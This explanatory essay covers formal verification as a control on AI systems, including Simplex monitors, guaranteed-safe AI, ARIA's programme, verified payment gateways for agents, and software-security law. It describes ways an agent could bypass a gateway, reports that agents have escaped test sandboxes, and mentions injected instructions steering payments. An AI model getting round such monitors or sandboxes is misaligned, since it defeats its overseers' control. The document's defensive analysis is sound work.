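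The switching rule has to allow for the worst the AI could do. After a check, the water can rise 0.5 metres before the next one, then up to 1 metre more while the valve closes. So the monitor should take over whenever it measures a level above 8.5 metres (10 − 1.5).

The proof that this works starts from a check when the water is at 8.5 metres or lower. At the next check, a minute later, it is at 9 metres at most. If it is above 8.5 metres, the valve closes and the water stops rising at or below 10 metres. Otherwise the AI keeps control and the same argument covers the next minute. The proof holds even if the AI is faulty or hostile.

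The drawback is that the AI can't use the top 1.5 metres of the tank normally. Checking every six seconds would raise the threshold to 8.95 metres.

Sha's examples included the Boeing 777, which had a new flight-control program and a secondary one based on the older 747's. Owners of old equipment could similarly keep the controller they already trust as a fallback for the AI that replaces it, though years of good service don't prove that the old controller is correct.

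Simplex needs working sensors and a safe state to fall back to. Closing a valve is safe for this tank, but a power grid has no fallback this simple, because cutting off the supply is one of the failures its operators want to prevent.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more general scheme called guaranteed safe AI. Engineers first build a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. They then write a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. For the tank, the world model includes the rate of rise and the valve's closing time, and the specification is the 10-metre limit.

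Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (no model) to level 5 (the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed). A black-box simulator is at level 1, and a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. They also rank specifications, up to level 7, which would capture everything people want in every context. A limit on a water level is easy to specify, but nobody is close to writing a level 7 specification.

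People are hard to predict, so the model can allow for a set of possible behaviours. If it allows for an operator pressing any button at any time, for instance, the proof would have to hold whichever button they press and whenever they press it.

The model may also be wrong. If its chance of error is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The true probability may be much higher, since many modelling errors do no harm, but the guarantee can be weak even when the proof is correct.

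### Omohundro, Tegmark and Dickson

In the 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that safety proofs could cover even drones and DNA synthesis machines. An untrusted AI could do the difficult work of designing a system and proving it safe, and a trusted checker would reject any design without a valid proof.

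A common objection to verification is the halting problem, which shows that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Omohundro replies that engineers only need to verify programs they have designed to be verifiable. This reply works for a small permissions checker, but not for a large network, which nobody designed to be verifiable. NIST (2026) has since used a proof based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue for continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems.

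Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

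Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. To predict exactly what a new virus would do, researchers would have to simulate a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Researchers would also lack enough data, since mapping a millionth of a human brain took 1.4 petabytes.

One commenter called this a straw man, because proving that a synthesiser won't make any pathogen on a list of known ones doesn't require a simulated body. That is correct, but the list wouldn't include new pathogens. Omohundro said his focus was protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, and cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. AI's proofs about Signal and other widely used code have confirmed that forecast, but better theorem proving doesn't provide a model of the human body.

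Another reply noted that, even in software, proving that a program withstands attack is much easier than proving that it never harms anything else. To prove that it never does harm, engineers would have to rule out every series of innocent-looking requests that could trigger an unknown bug in somebody's old database. The more unverified software stays in use, the more such bugs an agent could trigger.

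Dickson seems right about most physical and social outcomes, and Omohundro seems right about infrastructure. *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (Society Speaks, 2026), an online discussion page, summarises a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

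In November 2025, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled its machine-learning track just before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then dropped a second round of projects on physical systems, after its hope that high-risk AI might not become openly available had proved false.

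Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027 and concentrates first on cybersecurity. Its possible later applications still include controllers with a monitor and a backup, much like Simplex. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems whose connections have moved from dedicated wires to the internet. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still invites applications for cybersecurity work.

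ARIA cancelled the second round before anyone could attempt it, so none of this shows that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. But the programme now does more to protect infrastructure from AI than to let AI run it safely.

### An agent that can pay contractors

Payments are easier to specify than viruses. Suppose the electricity company lets its agent pay repair contractors, but only through this gateway:

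```
pay(payee, amount):
    if payee in approved and amount > 0 and spent + amount <= 10000:
        spent = spent + amount
        transfer(payee, amount)
    else:
        refuse
```

The specification requires the agent to pay only approved contractors and send no more than $10,000 a day. Every morning `spent` starts at zero. Each accepted payment increases `spent` by the amount sent and leaves `spent` at $10,000 or less. A refused payment sends no money and leaves `spent` unchanged. So the daily limit holds after any number of requests in any order.

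Trying to prove this also exposes mistakes. If the programmer had left out `amount > 0`, the agent could request a payment of −$5,000. A bank might ignore the request, but `spent` would fall by $5,000, and the agent could then exceed the limit by that amount. Running two requests at once could also break the limit. If the gateway checks two $4,000 requests while `spent` is still $6,000 and approves both, the total reaches $14,000, so it must finish one request before it starts another.

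The policy doesn't stop an approved contractor from fooling the agent with false invoices. That could cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year if nobody noticed.

### What people have built

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply the same reasoning to PocketFlow, a framework that connects AI models to tools. They treat the AI as a source of arbitrary requests and use the verification language Dafny to prove that the framework enforces its policy whatever the AI requests. AI agents wrote the specification and proof, with a barrier to stop them from restating the code as the specification. As far as Moon and Varshney know, nobody had verified an agent framework this way before. But PocketFlow's core is only about 100 lines long, and popular frameworks are far larger.

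CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, tracks where each piece of data came from. If an account number came from an email, a policy can block a payment to that account even when hidden instructions have led the model to attempt it. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, slightly fewer than the 84% completed by an undefended agent. Its guarantee depends on an interpreter that its developers hadn't proved correct.

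*enclawed* (2026) describes a system that gives each of an AI assistant's add-ons one of four trust levels. The highest level requires a machine-checkable proof that the add-on stays within its permissions, and the system repeats the checks each time the add-on loads. A similar rule could have helped Cryspen's libcrux library, whose build accepted some proofs without checking them.

Sandboxes need guarantees too. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. Most sandboxes rely on an unverified operating system. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux that let programs gain extra privileges and went undetected for nearly a decade. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) proposes using an automatic solver to check sandbox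 software for certain arithmetic faults, which would give a much weaker guarantee than seL4's full proof.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found demonstrated production use of only one approach, monitoring agents as they run. In December 2025, for example, Amazon announced a gateway that checks agents' tool calls against rules in Cedar, a permissions language with key properties proved in Lean. Such monitors usually check only one or a few steps ahead. In one experiment covered by the review, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. If the electricity company's agent cancelled one repair crew and the gateway then blocked payment to the replacement, the street could remain without power even though both steps followed the rules.

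### Fitting the layer late

A gateway protects the company's money only if the agent has no other way to spend it. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. It is easiest to satisfy when the agent is new and has three tools, for reading reports, looking up the network map and scheduling crews.

Two years later, the agent may also have a browser, a terminal and an employee's email account, each added to save time. It could then pay through the bank's website, edit the list of approved contractors from the terminal, or email a clerk to ask them to send the money. A proof can cover a payment request with two fields, but a terminal accepts any text as a command, and nobody can write a useful rule that covers every command. The company would have to restrict the terminal severely or leave it outside the guarantee.

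To add the gateway at that stage, the company has to find every password and connection the agent uses, revoke the ones that bypass the gateway and rebuild the work that relied on them. If 5% of the agent's 10,000 monthly jobs relied on them and each now took an employee 15 minutes, the work would take 125 hours a month, which is most of one person's time. At 40%, it would take 1,000 hours, or about seven people, and the company may have closed the department that used to do those jobs.

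Two things make a late start easier. Many agents already send tool requests in the Model Context Protocol's common format, which gives the company an obvious place to put a gateway, though the format itself guarantees nothing. The gateway also doesn't have to cover everything at once. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification ninth in importance on its research agenda and argues that verification can secure a substantial share of vulnerable components, even if it doesn't eliminate every risk.

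Stricter isolation is harder to add to a system already in use. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends that purpose-built facilities use rigorous partitions, one-way data links and formal methods to protect AI models from hostile governments. A company with an ordinary office network would have to rebuild much of it to copy that design. But it can require from the first day that payments and other irreversible actions go through one narrow gateway, even if nobody proves the gateway correct until years later.

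## Laws, purchasing rules and funding for verified software

A company can choose to put a gateway that has been proved correct around its AI agent. It has less control over the operating systems, libraries and controllers it buys, because their makers decide how much to verify. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires makers of ordinary software to prove it correct. Some rules do push them to prevent or repair vulnerabilities, and a few standards accept proofs as evidence.

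| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Role of proof |
|---|---|---|
| US memory-safety roadmaps | Voluntary, and the target date has passed | Not required |
| US government's software security form | Optional for each agency since January 2026 | Not required |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply, most others start in December 2027 | May count as evidence under a draft standard |
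| EU product liability directive | Covers products sold after 9 December 2026 | May help a maker defend itself |
| DO-333 (aircraft software) | In use | Can replace some tests and reviews |
| Common Criteria, top levels | In use where buyers ask for them | Required for parts of the design |

### Memory-safety roadmaps in the United States

In October 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a list of bad practices for companies whose software supports critical infrastructure. They called it dangerous to start a new product line in C or C++ when a memory-safe language would work, or to have no published memory-safety roadmap for an existing product by 1 January 2026. A roadmap explains which parts the maker will fix first, such as network-facing code. The revised list, CISA and the FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), is explicitly non-binding and exempts products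 whose announced support ends before 2030.

The deadline therefore passed without penalties. Three weeks later, the White House budget office (OMB) withdrew a stronger measure that had required federal agencies to get a signed statement about secure development from software producers before using certain products (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB rescinds the common form secure software attestation requirement*, 2026). Each agency now chooses its own checks.

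CISA is still asking for roadmaps. Its August 2026 review, described in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026), found that 41.5% of the vulnerabilities in its catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have been among the 25 worst nearly every year since 2019. Many of these are not memory faults. For example, in an injection flaw a program treats an attacker's data as a command, which can happen in Rust too.

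Hundreds of companies had pledged to build safer products under CISA's Secure by Design initiative, according to *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The initiative's former leaders started a non-profit in November 2026 to press for the same changes from outside government. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026), they argue that the industry's incentives still "reward speed to market over customer safety".

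### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a binding law that covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, design them to limit attacks, and supply free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

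The Act exempts medical devices, cars and certified aircraft equipment, which are especially slow to change and have their own EU rules. Products sold before December 2027 are subject only to the Act's reporting duties unless someone substantially modifies them. A security update that leaves a product's purpose unchanged generally doesn't count as a substantial modification, so owners needn't avoid patches to keep the exemption.

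Whether a proof helps a maker comply depends largely on technical standards that committees are still writing. If a product follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally accepted), authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The maker of an operating system must pay an outside assessor unless the product follows such a standard, in which case the maker can assess it.

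June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation and the verification company Proofcraft, told the seL4 Summit (2026) that the draft standard for operating systems originally didn't mention formal verification. The maker of a proved kernel would have received no credit for the proof and would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. Andronick proposed accepting proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality as ways of reducing risk, and the drafters agreed to all three. Andronick's organisations benefit from this change, but the complaint was reasonable, because scanning for faults that a proof has already excluded makes little sense.

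The change has no legal force yet. As of 11 November, the EU had not accepted any standard under the Cyber Resilience Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026). Seventeen drafts for particular kinds of product, including operating systems, were awaiting a formal vote. Most products aren't covered by any of the 17 and will depend on general standards that are also unfinished. Makers have about a year to prepare for requirements whose details could still change.

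### Liability for defective software

A new EU directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product for liability purposes. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It doesn't let a factory recover profits lost while a faulty controller was down, so it leaves out much of the harm that bad industrial software causes.

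Volunteers who develop open-source software outside any business are exempt, but a company that puts their code into a product it sells is not.

Cheaper proofs could also weaken a defence that makers have in most EU countries. They can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This would be harder to show for a missing bounds check if an affordable proof attempt would have exposed it. No court has ruled on this under the new directive, and judges might not expect every small firm to use the best tools available.

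In the United States, the Biden administration proposed in 2023 to make software companies more liable for insecure products. *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* (Livesay, 2025) reports that some people in the industry saw CISA's list of bad practices as a possible starting point for such liability. Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* (2023) objected that legally requiring people to write software in a certain way raises a free-speech problem, because software is a form of writing. That objection is much stronger against a law that dictates a programming language than against one that makes companies pay for injuries.

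### Standards that already credit proof

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, lets aircraft makers use formal analysis, including proofs, in place of some tests and reviews if they justify the method as sound. They must still run some tests on the actual hardware.

This credit saves money because the maker doesn't have to write and repeat the tests that proofs replace. Airbus was replacing some unit tests with proofs before DO-333. It had also been using the tool Astrée since 2003 to prove that flight-control software had no runtime errors, as Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) note in *Operationalizing a Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States*.

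Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, has seven assurance levels. Level 6 requires a formal model of the security policy, and level 7 adds a formal specification and design, with proofs that they agree. Neither requires a proof about the source code, so seL4's proof, which covers the code, goes further than level 7 in that respect. Few suppliers attempt level 7. The general agreement under which countries recognise one another's certificates covers only the lower levels, so an expensive higher-level certificate may not help a supplier sell abroad.

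### What people proposed in 2026

Kramer and colleagues come closest to proposing a requirement for verified components. Writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, they call for formal methods in the essential code of "Section 9" companies, where a cyberattack could cause a regional or national catastrophe. A task force of experts from national laboratories, universities and industry would help write the code. Companies that can't afford proofs yet would start with memory-safe languages.

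However, the new regulation they request concerns network security, such as checking every user and dividing networks into segments. They offer help with proofs but don't propose a legal duty to produce them. They also don't set a deadline, say which code is essential or explain what a proof would have to establish, so Congress would need to do much more work to turn the proposal into a requirement.

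Members of Congress have proposed milder measures. After regulators withdrew safeguards adopted in response to Chinese hacking, senators proposed a bill that would create voluntary security practices and independent certification for telephone companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). Representative Josh Gottheimer proposed a $100 million pilot to give infrastructure operators free access to leading AI models (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). Operators could use those models to look for bugs or write proofs, but would still need someone to fix the bugs and check the specifications.

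### Why nobody pays for the shared library

Suppose 2,000 companies build the same free parser into their products. Proving it correct and maintaining the proof would cost $100,000 and save each company $500 in emergency repairs. Together they would save $1 million, ten times the cost. But no company would spend $100,000 to save $500, and each would rather wait for another to pay. The volunteer who maintains the parser would do much of the work and receive none of the savings.

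Real software projects have also had few maintainers for their many users. Bradley and Sastry note that OpenSSL had five core developers when the Heartbleed bug exposed at least half a million servers. Dnsmasq, a network program found in many home routers, had one main maintainer in 2017, when researchers found serious memory faults in it.

Proving software correct can be profitable for a company large enough to capture the benefit itself. In *On Software Infrastructure* (Peisert, 2023), the computer scientist Sean Peisert points to Amazon and Microsoft, which run their own cloud software and so spend less on patching when they remove a whole class of bugs. He doubts that moral arguments will persuade other companies and thinks they will need the prospect of profit or the threat of liability. Because Amazon and Microsoft hadn't published the financial details, he called for a large public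 study of costs.

The remedies differ in how well they would work for the parser:

| Remedy | Effect on the $100,000 proof | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The 2,000 companies could share the cost at $50 each | Each proves its own altered copy, for up to $200 million in all |
| Purchasing preference | One company pays in order to win a valuable contract, and the rest benefit | The buyer gives in and accepts unproved software |
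| Liability | Each company gains more from a proof, but probably not $100,000 | Everyone still waits for somebody else |
| Public funding | The government pays directly | Funding stops and the proof falls out of date |
| Philanthropy | A donor pays, perhaps within weeks | The donor picks the wrong library or moves on |

Even if liability doubled each company's saving from $500 to $1,000, the proof would still not be worth buying alone. An insurer that covered 400 of the companies, and would otherwise have to pay the extra $500 for each, would save $200,000 and could profitably fund the proof itself. Liability affects a company more directly when it owns all the code in a widely sold product, because nobody else can provide the proof.

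Public funding seems the best fit for shared open-source code. Bradley and Sastry want the US government to put $50–75 million over five years into their Rust translation project, with payments tied to milestones. They want technology companies to contribute 30–40% of the total, and agencies to favour memory-safe products when buying software. Government already pays for some of the tools. DARPA's V-SPELLS programme, described by Kramer and colleagues, aims to let developers replace parts of an old system with verified code one at a time, and the military is testing it.

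Public funding could also come with security requirements. Congress generally doesn't require recipients of infrastructure funding to secure the infrastructure, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Last Mile Cybersecurity*. A grant for a new water plant could require a formally verified gateway in front of the plant's controllers, while there is no old software to replace.

Philanthropists can move faster than Congress. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* suggests paying for fellowships on several continents, online courses of two to three months, and engineers who would work inside companies and city governments. A firm like General Electric could apply for three or four of these engineers to secure one system. The essay also proposes rewards for finding soundness bugs in proof tools. Adam Chlipala replied that a single American university research group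 probably trains more people well for this work than all the AI-safety fellowships combined. Chlipala runs such a group and may be biased, but a few months is a short time to learn to judge a specification.

Donors can also offer open-source projects free proofs, much as Anthropic is publishing proofs about widely used libraries. Maintainers would still have to spend time on them. If reading the specification, accepting patches and adding the proof to the automatic build takes 20 hours per project, offers to 1,000 projects would require 20,000 hours of mostly unpaid work. Paying maintainers $100 an hour would add $2 million to the cost. That seems worth spending, given how few of Glasswing's bug reports maintainers have managed to address.

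### Two earlier mandates

The US Defense Department has twice tried to use its buying power to improve software. In the 1970s its contractors used hundreds of programming languages, so it sponsored a new one, Ada, whose strict checks catch many mistakes that C lets through. In 1983 the department told contractors to use Ada for new mission-critical systems. Congress made using Ada "where cost effective" a general legal requirement from 1991.

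Early Ada compilers were slow and expensive, and many projects obtained waivers from the Defense Department's requirement to use the language. Meanwhile, commercial programmers took up C and C++, which soon had more tools and far more programmers than Ada. A National Research Council committee concluded in the mid-1990s that the department should keep requiring Ada for warfighting software, where it had clear advantages, and drop the requirement elsewhere. In 1997 the department dropped the requirement entirely. Ada is still used in aircraft, railways and other safety-critical systems, and developers can prove properties of programs written in SPARK, a subset of Ada.

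The other attempt was the Orange Book, a set of security ratings for computer systems that the department published in 1983. The highest rating, A1, required a formal security model and a formal specification of the system's design, with proofs or careful arguments linking the two. Only a handful of products earned it. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s building a security kernel to meet A1, then cancelled it in 1990 while customers were testing it. The company expected too few sales, and export controls would have made the kernel hard to sell abroad.

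Both attempts suffered because the department, though a large customer, made up a shrinking share of the computer market. Evaluations could also take years, by which time buyers wanted newer machines. Suppliers also learn not to seek the highest rating when buyers ask for it but accept cheaper systems without it.

AI removes some of these problems. Suppliers can now verify ordinary C or Rust, so a rule needn't force programmers to use an unpopular language, and a computer can recheck a finished proof in far less time than an Orange Book evaluation took. But AI doesn't make buyers enforce their stated preferences. A government that announces a preference for verified parsers would have to reject some otherwise attractive bids that lack them, or suppliers will again conclude that it won't act on its preference.

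### When to introduce a requirement

If a law had required proofs for factory controllers before AI, a controller with 20,000 lines would have needed 10,000 working days, or about 45 person-years, at seL4's rate of half a working day per line. Most makers would have sought a waiver or left the market. At $3 a line, roughly what Microsoft's recent encryption work cost, the proof would cost $60,000, although a controller is harder to specify than a cipher.

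Waiting also makes a new rule harder to apply. At the race model's invented growth rate of 20% a year, compounded continuously, the stock of unverified software becomes about 2.7 times as large in five years. The more systems a rule would affect, the more owners will lobby for exemptions. Some will have a good case, because shutting down a working power station to replace its software could do more harm than the bugs.

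Exempting old systems from a rule can also keep them in use for longer. In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht argued that strict emission limits on new cars raise their price, so people keep older, dirtier ones for longer. If a software rule made new controllers more expensive and the share of old ones retired each year fell from 5% to 4%, the number of old controllers would take 17 years to halve instead of 14. Setting a fixed end date for the exemption or helping owners pay for replacements would weaken this effect.

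Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is easiest to regulate before its effects are known, is milder here than for most young technologies because the harm memory faults cause is already well known. The main uncertainty is when proofs will be cheap enough, so lawmakers could write a rule now that takes effect only when the price falls. For example, the rule might require makers to prove new network-facing parsers correct, starting two years after three independent suppliers offer such proofs for $5 a line or less. Proving a 5,000-line parser correct would then cost at most $25,000, which is 25 cents per device for a company selling 100,000 devices but $500 per device for one selling 50. The rule would probably need a lower price limit, or a subsidy, for small producers.

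Such triggers can backfire. A 2002 New Jersey law would have limited dealers to selling "smart" handguns, which fire only for authorised users, within a few years of the first one going on sale anywhere in the country. Opponents pressed dealers not to stock any, and the state replaced the requirement in 2019. Software makers who dislike verification might similarly avoid offering it at a price that triggers a duty. A public body could reduce this risk by commissioning sample proofs every year and publishing their costs, which would also provide some of the data Peisert asked for.

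A sensible order would be to fund proofs of shared libraries now and have governments prefer verified parts where several suppliers offer them. Mandates could follow, starting with chokepoints such as new isolation kernels, update checkers and network gateways.

### Paper compliance

OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) justified withdrawing the government's software security rules by arguing that they "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". That criticism is partly fair, because a signed form records what a company says about its practices and doesn't show whether its product is safe. But letting each agency set its own rules could mean that suppliers face many different forms, or no serious check.

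Makers could just as easily treat a rule about proof as paperwork. If a law required only that software be "formally verified", a maker could choose a specification so weak that even a useless program satisfies it, such as a `get` function that always returns −1. The maker could also verify one small module and advertise the whole product as verified. Or it could list a module as verified when the build had never checked the proof, as happened with Cryspen's libcrux.

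To prevent this, a rule would have to specify the property, such as memory safety for every input, and require a proof that the exact version being sold has it. The rule should also require a list of everything the proof assumes. The buyer or regulator could then run the proof checker themselves. Getting a false claim past a proof checker is much harder than getting one past a questionnaire. Peisert quotes Amazon's engineers arguing that proofs others can recheck may also make certification cheaper.

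Rechecking proofs works best for memory safety, because a regulator can demand the same property from the software in a pump, a router or a payroll system. For functional correctness, someone independent also has to read the maker's specification, and few regulators employ people who can.
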